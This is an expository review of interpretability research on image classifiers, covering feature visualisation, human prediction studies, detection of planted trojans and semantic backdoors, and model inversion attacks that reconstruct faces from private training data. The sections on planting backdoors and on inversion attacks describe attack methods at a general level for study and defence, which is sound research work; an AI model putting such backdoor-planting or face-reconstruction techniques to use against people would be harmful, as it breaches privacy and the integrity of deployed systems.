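Both f and g are monotone and convex, with a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1. But at x = 0.9, f gives 0.9 and g gives about 0.005, so any single prediction there is wrong by at least 0.447 for one of them. If x measures how closely an input resembles an ideal cat, f is a detector that responds to partial resemblance, while g responds only to near-perfect cats. The two detectors have identical class images but respond differently to most photographs of cats.

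Photographs often produce activations well below the maximum. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports that, in a model that predicts human brain activity, an image synthesised by search activated the model's version of a face-selective brain area about four times as strongly as a portrait photograph did. The paper cautions that this doesn't mean the model treats the image as a face in any everyday sense.

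*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a maximum can be untypical even if the search uses an accurate prior. Imagine images made of 150,528 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The most probable image is all zeros, but nearly every image drawn at random lies at a distance of about 388 from it, the square root of 150,528. A search that maximises a class score plus the log of a prior also looks for a peak, which may be far from typical images.

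The theorems describe only the worst case, though. They cover every function that shares the extremes, including functions that training might never produce, and they measure the error at the worst possible input, which might be an image of static. So they don't show that people typically misread trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn. This makes misreadings possible but doesn't show that they are common. The researchers also showed that one can build networks whose class images have nothing to do with their behaviour on photographs, with almost no change in accuracy.

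The theorems are also limited because most searches don't return an unpenalised maximum. Compare 3x₁ − x₂ with x₁ − 3x₂ + 2, where both pixels range from 0 to 1. Both functions have a maximum of 3 at (1, 0) and a minimum of −1 at (0, 1), but at (1, 1) the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. An unpenalised search can't distinguish them because it pushes each pixel to its limit, but a penalised search can. In the earlier three-pixel example, the penalised search returned m + w/(2μ), so anyone who knows m and μ can subtract m and multiply by 2μ to recover every weight. Geirhos and colleagues remark that regularisation could make prediction reliable for functions of this kind.

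A class image should be more informative about how a deep network treats photographs if the network is nearly linear between the photographs and the image. Geirhos and colleagues tested this idea on 84 units of Inception-V1. They started searches from photographs, measured how sharply the gradient turned from step to step, and compared this with how well people had predicted each unit's responses in an earlier experiment. People did better on units whose gradient turned less at the beginning of the search (rank correlation −0.36). A second measure of linearity, how far the search strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's performance (0.02), so the study supports the idea only weakly.

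### Can people predict a unit's response?

Experiments can measure how often people misread trained networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants reference images for a channel in the middle of Inception-V1. The references were either synthesised images or ImageNet photographs, and they included images that activated the channel very strongly and very weakly. Participants then chose which of two new photographs activated the channel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

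Ten people took part in the main experiment. They chose correctly 82% of the time after seeing synthesised images and 92% after seeing photographs. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than laypeople, and the gap between photographs and synthesised images was wider. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones.

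The participants therefore learned something from the synthesised images. But the task was designed to be easy, since one new photograph came from the top of the channel's activation range and the other from the bottom. Natural reference images also had an advantage, because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation should help people understand how units respond to natural inputs. That is a good answer if the aim is to describe the channel's behaviour faithfully. It is less convincing if the aim is to identify the cues the channel uses, since a participant who has seen nine dogs on grass can pick out another dog on grass without knowing whether the channel responds to the dog or the grass.

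Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task that depends more directly on the cue. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible, and the other as little as possible. Participants had to say which copy activated the channel more. There were five conditions, each with fifty online participants, which differed only in the reference images.

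| Task | No references | Synthesised images | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, main experiment | Near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak references | Not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Second experiment, one strong reference | Not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered patches | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

On this task, photographs were no longer more helpful than synthesised images, but synthesised images raised accuracy by only 7 points over no references. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered, was right 63% of the time without any information about the channel. Mixing synthesised images with photographs, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, made no significant difference. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the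 online participants, so a lack of effort is unlikely to explain the low scores.

*Feature Visualization* presented optimisation as a way to separate what causes a unit's response from what only accompanies it. If people could read those causes off the images, their predictions should have been more accurate than this. Accuracy varied widely around the averages, with some channels easy to predict and most close to chance. The square patches also made the test somewhat imprecise, because they often can't cover exactly the part of the image that matters.

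These experiments used unnamed channels in the middle of the network, but class units have names. Someone who knows that a unit stands for "cow" can already predict most of its responses, so a class image is useful mainly where the unit's behaviour differs from what its name suggests, as with the arms attached to the dumbbells in *Inceptionism*. A good test would give one group the name alone and another the name and the class image, then ask both to predict the unit's response to photographs such as a cow on a beach.

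### Networks trained to resist small changes

Class images usually become much more recognisable if the network has gone through *adversarial training*. At each training step, a program finds the small change δ to the image that most increases the error, with no pixel changing by more than ε. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered image. In symbols, training minimises the average of

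max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

where L is the error for image x with label y.

A classifier that adds up weighted pixels shows why adversarial training changes the pictures. Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 4/255, or about 0.016, and that 1,000 pixels are each 0.01 brighter in a typical cow photograph. If each has a weight of 1, together they add 10 to the cow score. But the attacker can darken each pixel by 0.016 and subtract about 16, so adversarial training drives these weights towards zero. A pixel that is 0.2 brighter still adds 0.184 after the attack and keeps its weight. Ordinary training uses both kinds of pixel, because even the small differences help classify unaltered photographs.

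A search on the ordinary classifier therefore changes all the faint pixels too, which can obscure the rest of the picture, whereas a search on the adversarially trained classifier mostly changes pixels whose differences are large enough to see. Deep networks are more complicated, but much the same probably happens in them, with faint patterns called non-robust features in place of faint pixels.

Adversarially trained networks give clearer class images, but Lee and Chung (2026) note in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* that these networks rely on different features from standard ones. Studying the class images of an adversarially trained version therefore isn't enough to understand an ordinary classifier. The adversarially trained version also tends to be less accurate. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Geirhos and colleagues examined classified 63.9% of ImageNet test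 photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for a standard one.

The synthesised images may be more faithful to the robust network than to a standard one. Geirhos and colleagues found that photographs and synthesised images activated the robust network's units to more similar degrees than in a standard network, and that some units responded more strongly to the best photograph than to the synthesised image. This makes it safer to predict a unit's response to photographs from its synthesised image. Their theorems also allow an exception for functions that change slowly enough, and adversarial training limits how fast the output changes near the training photographs. But the synthesised images were still clearly different from photographs. A small detector trained to distinguish Inception-V1's synthesised images from photographs did so with 99.2% accuracy on the robust network, without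 retraining.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes searches on 12 class units of a robust ResNet-50, each starting from ten photographs of the class. The searches found images that had very different pixels from the photograph but activated the unit just as strongly, as well as images that stayed fairly close to the photograph but silenced the unit. Large pixel differences don't always mean that the content has changed much, since even moving a cat sideways changes most pixels. But the results do mean that a single high-scoring image can't show the range of inputs to which the unit responds.

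Comparing reconstructions from the same network can be more informative than interpreting one on its own. Lee and Chung identified 5,217 training images that all 60 of their robustly trained ResNet-18 networks misclassified, and 21,899 that all 60 got right. They reconstructed examples from both groups using a network's internal activity. The reconstructions were clear for the correctly classified images and distorted for the misclassified ones. Since the method was the same for both groups, its prior can't easily explain the difference. The examples are only illustrations, but they fit the view that the network fails to extract useful features from the difficult images.

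### Recognisable images and faithful ones

Researchers have also tried to make class images from standard networks look more like photographs. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) search for an image that produces realistic activity inside the network, rather than the usual high score. They record how strongly each channel responds across its positions to a random selection of real photographs of the class. They then adjust a synthesised image until its channels show a similar spread of strong and weak responses.

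The method matches a channel's responses to the synthesised image with its responses to photographs by rank. Suppose a channel has four positions, with responses of 0.1, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 to the synthesised image, and the sorted average for the photographs is 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The targets for the four positions are then 0, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss is the mean squared difference, here 0.01. The loss doesn't depend on where in the photographs the responses occurred, but a pattern that repeats all over the synthesised image produces too many strong responses and raises the loss. The full method sums this loss over several layers and adds penalties for roughness and large pixel values.

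VITAL uses more outside information than DeepInversion, which relies on the network's stored statistics. Görgün and colleagues tested how recognisable the images were by running them through CLIP, a separate model that matches pictures with text. They also tested other methods, including Fourier-based search (the approach from *Feature Visualization*) and MACO, which keeps the strength of each spatial frequency at the level of a typical image. The results for a ResNet-50 were as follows.

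| Images | ResNet-50 gives the intended class | CLIP gives the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | Not reported | 69.1% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 29.9% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| Fourier-based search | 21.3% | 6.7% |

The low figures in the middle column are surprising because MACO and Fourier-based search are designed to raise the score of the intended class. However, a search can raise that score and still leave another class with a higher one. VITAL avoids this problem, and its images also did better with 58 participants. The participants rated them as better matches for a class name, and when they described the images without knowing the class, their descriptions were closer to the right answer.

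However, the CLIP scores and human ratings measure only appearance, because neither CLIP nor the participants had any information about what the ResNet-50 responds to. For one of the other networks, a vision transformer, CLIP recognised 68.2% of VITAL's images and 64.8% of real photographs. This suggests that the images are unusually typical examples of their classes, but it doesn't show what the network uses. The middle column does involve the network, but it shows only that the network classifies the image correctly, as it usually would a photograph of a cow.

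Another weakness of the basic method as evidence about a class unit is that its loss compares activity in earlier layers and has no term for the class score. Suppose someone swapped the last-layer weights for "cow" and "horse", so that the network classified cows as horses. A search that maximises the cow score would now produce something more like a horse, but VITAL's image for "cow" would stay the same, because it depends on cow photographs and on layers that the swap didn't change. Similarly, if earlier layers detect both cows and grass but the cow unit uses only the grass, the image will tend to show both. Görgün and colleagues also have a version that weights each response by its estimated relevance to the chosen unit, which could reduce the problem to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

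VITAL's images would probably do well on the path test, because the method optimises them to reproduce the activity that the test measures. A good result would therefore mostly reflect how the images were made, and would be little evidence of which cue the class unit uses.

Recognisability can be worth measuring for its own sake, especially when experts are supposed to learn from the images. In *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) made class images from a network that sorts microscope images of bowel tissue into nine types. Four pathologists labelled the class images and real scans. Their agreement with one another was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the class images on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

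The pathologists could still recognise several tissues, including clusters of immune cells and fat, which they identified by its large empty bubbles. They often disagreed about smooth muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, though they had separated muscle from other tissues well on the real scans. The network was also highly accurate on real scans, so whatever it uses to tell these two tissues apart is either missing from the class images or present in a form the pathologists couldn't read. Gustav and colleagues say that they measured whether experts interpret the images consistently, and that the images are not faithful reconstructions of how the network decides.

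Zhou and colleagues propose showing a range of images instead of the one with the highest score. If p(x) is how common an image is and s(x) is how strongly it activates a feature, they draw images with probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(β · s(x))

where β sets how strongly to favour high activations. Suppose 90% of photographs have an activation of 0, 9% have 1 and 1% have 2. With β = 2, the shares become about 43%, 31% and 26%. Strong responses are now much more common, but moderate ones remain. Of all the ways to reach a given average activation, this one changes the distribution of natural images the least. It addresses the problem with f(x) = x and g(x) = x⁵⁰ to some extent, because the two would produce different collections of images even though they share a maximum.

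Zhou and colleagues used a diffusion model to supply p(x). They compared their method with two others on 100 internal features of DINOv3, a large vision model, after adjusting all three to produce similar activations. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared idea. The new method averaged 2.92, against 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers an image generator with text. The raters didn't score sets of real photographs, which had been the hardest baseline to beat in the prediction experiments. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a prior based on natural images may hide evidence that the model uses but that doesn't look natural. If a classifier relies on a faint texture that no person would notice, a method that favours realistic pictures may leave it out and still get high ratings.

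## Can synthesised images uncover something known to have been planted in a network?

Nobody can check whether an interpretation of an ordinary network's class image is right, because nobody knows exactly which cues the network uses. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. They train a network to give a chosen label when an image contains a chosen feature, the trigger, and then test whether synthesised images help other people find the trigger. Security researchers call this planted association a trojan or a backdoor.

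Planting also reduces the problem of priors. If someone has trained a network to label photographs containing forks as cicadas, a fork in the image synthesised for "cicada" almost certainly comes from the network, because no ordinary image generator would put one there.

### Twelve triggers

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 that classifies ImageNet photographs. They altered or relabelled a few of the photographs, then trained the network for two more passes through the data. Four of the triggers were patches, small pictures such as a smiley face pasted into the photograph. Four were styles, such as jaguar fur or wood grain, applied to the whole photograph. The other four were objects already in the photograph (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut), and for these the researchers changed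 only the label.

They altered about one photograph in 3,000 for each patch or style, and relabelled about one in 1,500 for each object. On new photographs, the patches produced the planted label 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the objects only 31% to 43%.

The researchers then tried seven existing ways of synthesising images. Four of them maximise the activity of either the unit for the planted label or units further inside the network that are linked to it. For each of these two choices, the researchers represented the image either by its spatial frequencies, as in *Feature Visualization*, or through a pattern network, a small network that produces the image and whose weights the search adjusts. The other three methods look for a patch that makes the network give the planted label when pasted into other photographs. One of these, TABOR, penalises large patches, and another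 creates the patch with an image generator.

They also added two methods of their own. One retrains the generator to produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a collection of real images for those that the network processes most like the synthetic patches, so its output is not strictly a reconstruction.

For each method, 100 people saw ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four triggers of each kind.

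| Method | Patches | Styles | Objects | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class unit, spatial frequencies | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner units, spatial frequencies | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class unit, pattern network | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Inner units, pattern network | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Patch drawn by a generator | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
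| Retrained generator (new) | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE (new) | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Images from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The standard class visualisation, in the first row, was no better than guessing. The pattern network did much better, raising the share of correct answers for the smiley face from 12% to 97%. Both methods used the same classifier and class unit, so how the image was represented during the search must have determined whether people could see a cue known to be in the network. A class image that shows no sign of a cue is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use it.

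People probably found the triggers that the methods could draw well. A generator trained on photographs of objects can easily draw a sandwich, but a small patch is a poor way to show a change to the whole photograph. TABOR did best on styles, and for those the researchers had let it alter the entire image. The strength of the association doesn't explain the results, because people hardly ever recognised the styles, which almost always changed the label, and the best methods most often revealed the objects, which had the weakest effect.

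With the retrained generator's images, 96% of people identified the apple and all of them identified the sandwich, but only 1% identified the fork. That is far below the rate expected from guessing, so the fork images must have drawn people towards a wrong answer, and people could not have told this from the images alone.

### Guessing the secret triggers

Choosing from eight options is much easier than finding an unknown fault, so a competition that ended in March 2024 included a harder task. Entrants had to identify four secret object triggers that had also been planted in the network, using any method they liked. The other task was to beat the 49% in the last row of the table with a new method. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one team set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator. Methods now exist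 that help people find all the patches and objects, but the styles are still hard to find.

Two entries got all four secret triggers right, two got three and one got one, according to MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. The guesses were as follows.

| Planted label | Secret trigger | Modified generator | TextCAVs | FEUD | Prototype Generation | SNAFUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn mower | Spoon | Wooden spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon |
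| Drum | Carrot | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot | Barrel |
| Coho salmon | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair | White dog |
| Punching bag | Potted plant | Flowerpot | Potted plant | Potted plant | Christmas tree | Boxing gloves |

These results are stronger evidence than the survey, because nobody would guess at random that a network labels an image a drum because it contains a carrot. The triggers were also weak, changing the label only 18% to 40% of the time. But the entrants knew there was something to find and which four labels to examine. They also had the network, so they could test a guess before submitting it.

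Two of the wrong answers suggest why the task is hard. A barrel looks like a drum, and boxing gloves go with a punching bag, so SNAFUE may have picked up what the network had learned about these classes from ordinary images rather than the planted trojans. Prototype Generation, which synthesises class images with a very weak prior, ran into the same difficulty. Maximising the class score tended to hide the trojan behind stronger natural features of the class, so the paper changed the objective.

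Both entries with four correct answers compared the trojaned network with one that had no trojans. The modified generator used differences between the two networks' predictions. TextCAVs doesn't synthesise images. It measures how sensitive a class is to concepts described in words, and keeps the concepts that matter to the trojaned network but not to the clean one. So the best results don't show what someone could find from images synthesised from a single network.

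### Splitting a class in two

Planting can also test whether an image reflects the make-up of a whole class. In their 2016 work with an image generator, Nguyen and colleagues noticed that some class images showed a complete, centred object, while others showed only part of an object or a patch of texture. They wanted to know whether the method was failing or whether the photographs in those classes also looked like that.

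They took five classes whose synthesised images were poor: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest, a kind of antelope. They moved the photographs showing standard views, such as a whole bus or a standing terrier, into five new classes, and added altered copies until these classes were as large as the others. Then they trained a new network on all 1,005 classes. The synthesised images for the new classes showed whole buses and standing terriers, while those for the original five classes, which kept the remaining photographs, still looked like the earlier, poor ones.

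This supports the view that the images depend on what is in the class. Standard views made up only 2% (school buses) to 18% (cups) of the original classes, compared with 19% to 49% of five classes that had given good images.

The split also made the test easier. As with the cut-up and blurred photographs in the researchers' other experiment, the network had to learn the same difference that they then looked for in the images. The new school bus class also consisted mostly of altered copies of a few pictures, since 2% of a class of about 1,300 photographs is only about 26. It should be much easier to represent 26 similar photographs in a class image than a varied collection of 1,300.

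### Subtler changes

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, tested changes that are harder to see. They trained or collected 24 unusual networks and compared them with 12 normal ones that differed only in their random starting points. One method they tested, Caricatures, takes a photograph and synthesises an image that produces the same activity in a chosen layer, but exaggerated.

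A network's score was the distance between its images and those of the normal networks, divided by the average distance between the normal networks' own images. If the first distance is 0.6 and the second 0.5, the score is 1.2. A method counted as detecting an unusual network if that network's average score over 50 photographs was higher than that of every normal network.

Caricatures detected all six networks with a backdoor, as well as those whose accuracy had dropped noticeably, for example because they had trained on very noisy images. But caricatures detected only one of four networks trained on photographs with the number of the correct class printed in the corner. They missed all three networks trained without a particular class, such as backpacks, and one trained on photographs with blurred faces. None of the other four methods, which mark the influential parts of a photograph, detected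 these last two kinds of change either.

The 50 photographs had no numbers printed on them, which may explain some of the misses. Denain and Steinhardt therefore also tested whether photographs with the cue scored higher than photographs without it. For the printed numbers, Caricatures mostly did little better than chance. For backdoors, it did well in the last layer tested and much worse in most earlier ones. So even when the images showed that a network was unusual, they often didn't show which inputs it treated differently.

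Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (*DEXTER*, 2025) planted a more diffuse bias. They trained classifiers to distinguish the faces of people in their twenties from those of people in their fifties. In one training set, men were over-represented in one age group and women in the other. Their method searches for words that make the image generator Stable Diffusion produce pictures that the classifier scores highly for a given class. A language model then describes 50 of these pictures and writes a report on the classifier's biases.

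People rated the reports at about 4 out of 5, but they already knew how each training set was biased, so they weren't discovering the bias from the reports. The researchers also compared each report with one written from the training photographs. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the reports scored 0.91 and 0.92 for the biased classifier and 0.85 and 0.91 for the balanced one. These scores are hard to interpret because any two reports about faces sorted by age probably have a lot in common.

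A practical test on other data was more convincing. In a collection of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men, and an ordinary classifier was only 48% accurate on the group where it did worst. Carnemolla and colleagues used words found by their method to pick out photographs the classifier was likely to get wrong, then retrained it with more emphasis on those photographs. Worst-group accuracy rose to 91%, about as high as with methods that use group labels. The words must have been useful, but some may reflect the language model and the image generator more than the classifier, since both would associate blond hair with women anyway.

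### A foreign category hidden inside a class

In a *semantic backdoor*, the planted material is a whole category of natural images, so there is no single patch or object to look for. A network might learn to label fruit and vegetables as horses, for instance. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection agency that orders a network from a company and wants to know whether the company has hidden such a backdoor in it. The agency chose the training data and method, so it can train its own comparison networks, usually 14 clean and 14 poisoned.

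It then inverts the suspect network to get ten images per class. The search starts from a real training image of class y, with activity h in the layer just before the class scores. It looks for new activity h* that minimises

γ · cos(h, h*) − p_y(h*)

where p_y is the probability of class y, cos measures how similar the two patterns of activity are, and γ is 0.1. The result is activity that the network confidently labels "horse" but that is unlike the activity a real horse produces. A second search then finds an image that produces this activity. It adjusts the weights of a generator network rather than individual pixels, which favours realistic pictures.

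The agency runs these images through the suspect network and the clean ones, and measures how much their class scores differ. If the typical difference exceeds a threshold set with the comparison networks, it concludes that the suspect is poisoned. Berta and colleagues report the results as

J = share of poisoned networks caught + share of clean networks cleared − 1

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect record. Catching 13 of 14 poisoned networks and clearing 13 of 14 clean ones gives 0.86.

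In the basic tests, the inverted images had no advantage over ordinary test photographs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, both scored 0.86 with normally trained networks. With adversarially trained networks, the test photographs scored 1.00 and the inverted images stayed at 0.86. On face recognition, the inverted images scored only 0.07, or 15 right out of 28.

The inverted images became useful when the company tried to hide the backdoor by training the poisoned network to imitate a clean one on ordinary photographs. In a mixed test with 50 networks, some of them disguised this way, the inverted images scored 0.72, with 43 correct verdicts, and the test photographs scored 0.48, with 37. This makes sense, because a network disguised on ordinary photographs can only show signs of the backdoor on other inputs.

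The image prior contributed to this success by making the images more informative about the network, as well as better-looking. When the researchers removed the generator and adjusted the pixels directly, detection of the disguised networks got worse at almost every level of disguise. This is probably because a search without a prior can reach the required activity with static that has little to do with the planted category.

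In one example, the inverted images for "horse" from a network poisoned with fruit and vegetables looked like fruit. This is a striking success because horses look nothing like fruit. But it is a single example from an adversarially trained network, and the detection scores don't show that it is typical. Poisoned networks also tended to assign unfamiliar images to the poisoned classes, even when the images were unrelated to the planted category. An inverted image could therefore look strange enough to reveal that a network was poisoned without showing what someone had planted.

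### From planted cues to ordinary knowledge

A planted cue is usually easier to find than a natural one. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that planting tends to create a strong link between trigger and label, which may make trojans much easier to find than real faults. The competition's organisers call their benchmark a "basic sanity check". Failure is therefore more informative than success. There is little reason to trust a method with fainter cues if it can't reveal a smiley face that changes the label 96% of the time, while revealing the face shows only that the method can find a cue of that kind.

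In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) review a US intelligence community research programme on trojans. They judge that reconstructing the trigger from the network was arguably the most successful way to detect a trojan. They also found that networks often develop "natural trojans" by learning shortcuts from their training data, such as using grass to recognise cows. Success in finding planted triggers is good evidence that similar methods can find these shortcuts.

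This is weaker evidence that an image of a cow on grass reveals such a shortcut, because the grass, unlike the pairing of the fork and the cicada, could have come from the prior. The experiments with unrelated triggers do not test this case, where a prior is most likely to mislead.

Most of a classifier's knowledge is probably spread across many weak cues, unlike a planted shortcut. Suppose a trigger adds 8 to a class score and 100 ordinary cues add 0.1 each. The ordinary cues add 10 in total, more than the trigger, but an image that leaves out 20 of them loses only 2 points, while one that leaves out the trigger loses 8. A high-scoring image will therefore tend to include the trigger but may omit many of the ordinary cues. To test in the same way whether images show this more diffuse knowledge, researchers would have to plant many weak cues of known strength and check whether they appear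 in the right proportions.

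## Do inverted face images show the people in the training data?

Anyone who holds the private training photographs can compare a reconstructed face with the person it is supposed to show. For years, researchers mostly used a second neural network to make this comparison. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this network often labels a reconstruction as the right person when human viewers don't see that person in it.

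### How researchers score an inversion

The standard score, *attack accuracy*, is the share of reconstructions that an *evaluation model* assigns to the intended person. The evaluation model is a second classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target, the network under attack. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, describe it as a proxy for a human observer. A second classifier is needed because the search optimises every image to score highly on the target.

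In one test, the target network sorted handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and the image generator was trained only on digits from 5 to 9. When used to reconstruct a 0, the 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues tended to produce a 6. The target classified these images as 0s because it had no class for 6. The attack scored only 8% on the evaluation model, which could recognise all ten digits.

Evaluation models for faces usually assign every image to one of the people in the private set, typically 530 or 1,000 of them, and have no output for a face that belongs to somebody else. They are very accurate on photographs of those people. Peng and colleagues report accuracies of 96.53% and 94.87% for their high-resolution evaluation models on FaceScrub and CelebA, two collections of celebrity photographs. But these tests leave out synthetic faces that resemble nobody in the set.

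Two other measures usually accompany the score. The *feature distance* compares activity in a late layer of some network, φ, for the reconstruction x_r and for each private photograph x of the target person, and takes the smallest difference:

d = min ‖φ(x_r) − φ(x)‖

If φ is the evaluation model, the distance shares that model's weaknesses, so many researchers use FaceNet, a separate face recognition network. The other measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares the set of reconstructions with a set of private photographs and is low when the two have similar features overall. It measures realism and variety, but shuffling the names on the reconstructions would not change it. To compute a further measure, the knowledge extraction score, researchers train a new classifier on the reconstructions.

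Li and colleagues warned in 2024 that attack accuracy depends largely on how similar the evaluation model is to the target model, for example in design and training. Even so, attack accuracy has remained the main measure of progress.

### Showing the faces to a viewer

Ho and colleagues replaced the evaluation model with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google language model that handles both text and pictures. They showed it each reconstruction next to four real photographs of the target person and asked whether the pictures showed the same person, allowing for differences in age, lighting, hairstyle and glasses. They re-judged 27 combinations of five attacks, four defences, nine target networks and several collections of private and public pictures.

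One set-up used PPA (Plug & Play Attacks), a common attack that searches inside a ready-made face generator, on a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub. The standard score was 91.39%, but the judge said yes to only 28.37% of the faces. The evaluation model had accepted 94.58% of the faces that the judge accepted and 90.09% of those that the judge rejected. Together these rates reproduce the standard score:

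0.2837 × 94.58% + 0.7163 × 90.09% ≈ 91.4%

Out of 1,000 reconstructions, about 268 passed both tests and 645 passed only the evaluation model's. So the judge didn't recognise the person in seven out of ten of the reconstructions officially counted as successes. The evaluation model accepted nearly the same share of the faces the judge rejected as of those it accepted, so its result hardly helps to predict the judge's. For PLG-MI, another attack, on a network trained on CelebA, the evaluation model accepted 99.49% of the faces the judge rejected and 98.46% of those the judge accepted.

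The evaluation model and the judge can accept similar shares of faces but still disagree about which ones. In one set-up with KED-MI, the attack by Chen and colleagues, the evaluation model accepted 73.13% of the faces and the judge accepted 69.53%, but only about 52% passed both tests. Another 21% passed only the evaluation model's test, and 18% passed only the judge's.

The standard score can also rank targets in the wrong order. Under PPA, it was 11.91 points lower for a MaxViT, a more recent type of network, than for the ResNet18, which suggests the MaxViT leaks less. But the judge's acceptance rate was 1.82 points higher for the MaxViT's faces. For dog breeds, the two scores were closer, at 81.98% and 74.58%, perhaps because a picture only has to show the right breed, not a particular dog.

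The acceptance rates of the evaluation model and the judge differed most with a generator trained on MetFaces, a collection of 1,336 faces from works of art. An attack called IF-GMI used this generator on a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub. The evaluation model accepted 72.50% of the resulting faces, and the judge accepted 1.56%.

### How reliable is the judge?

Ho and colleagues tested the judge on pairs with known answers. Some pairs consisted of real photographs, and others used reconstructions from ten set-ups. Four people labelled each of the 300 reconstructions, and the researchers kept the 215 on which at least three people agreed.

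| Images | Judge says yes, same person | Judge says yes, different person |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub photographs | 93.84% | 4.41% |
| CelebA photographs | 94.88% | 8.25% |
| Reconstructions, according to human labels | 95.16% | 22.88% |

The 1.56% match rate for the painted faces is not evidence of likeness, because the judge matches photographs of two different people more often than that.

The last row of the table is less comfortable for the new method, because the judge accepted more than a fifth of the reconstructions that people had rejected. Its errors can be taken into account. If a share p of the faces really show the person, the judge's yes rate should be p·t + (1 − p)·u, where t is its yes rate for true matches and u its yes rate for false ones. Solving for p gives

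p = (yes rate − u) / (t − u)

For the PPA result of 28.37%, the error rates from FaceScrub photographs give p ≈ 27%, and those from the reconstructions give p ≈ 8%. The second estimate may be too low, since u clearly varies between set-ups and can't have been much above 1.56% for the painted faces. Even if u were zero, p would be only about 30%. The judge's figure is quite uncertain, but no plausible correction brings it near 91%.

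In a separate comparison with human judgements, the judge wrongly accepted 15.13% of faces and the evaluation model 43.70%. Ho and colleagues don't explain why the judge's rate is lower here than in the table. The evaluation model's rate is also well below the 90.09% from the PPA set-up, which is a reason not to treat the worst set-ups as typical, although the samples may differ.

The judge's answers were fairly stable. The yes rate averaged 29.19% across three wordings of the question, with a standard deviation of 3.21 points, and hardly changed with different sets of real photographs. Gemini 2.5 gave a yes rate of 29.08%. The result is therefore repeatable, though related models could make the same mistakes. The people in both collections are celebrities, so the judge may have been trained on many pictures of them, which would help it more with real photographs than with reconstructions.

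Other models could be much worse judges. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2025) found that multimodal models lag behind specialised face recognition systems on tasks that demand high precision. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also measured the equal error rate, at which a system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects the same share of pairs. This rate ranged from 16% to 34% for four of the weaker general-purpose models on one benchmark. Neither result concerns Gemini directly, but they mean that anyone who changes the judge has to test it again.

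### What the outside faces contribute

Inverted faces generally depend on the generator's training pictures, and the painted faces are an extreme case. Ho and colleagues ran three attacks on a VGG16, an older type of network, trained on 1,000 people from CelebA. The generator was trained on either other people in CelebA or FFHQ, a collection of 70,000 faces from the photo site Flickr.

| Attack | Standard score, CelebA generator | Standard score, FFHQ generator | Judge, CelebA generator | Judge, FFHQ generator |
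|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLG-MI | 98.73% | 88.67% | 73.73% | 48.47% |
| LOMMA | 90.13% | 63.07% | 79.93% | 55.27% |
| KED-MI | 73.13% | 42.47% | 69.53% | 38.07% |

The judge's yes rate fell by 25 to 31 points with the FFHQ generator. The private photographs were the same throughout, so the drop can't be due to a difference in what the target had learned about them.

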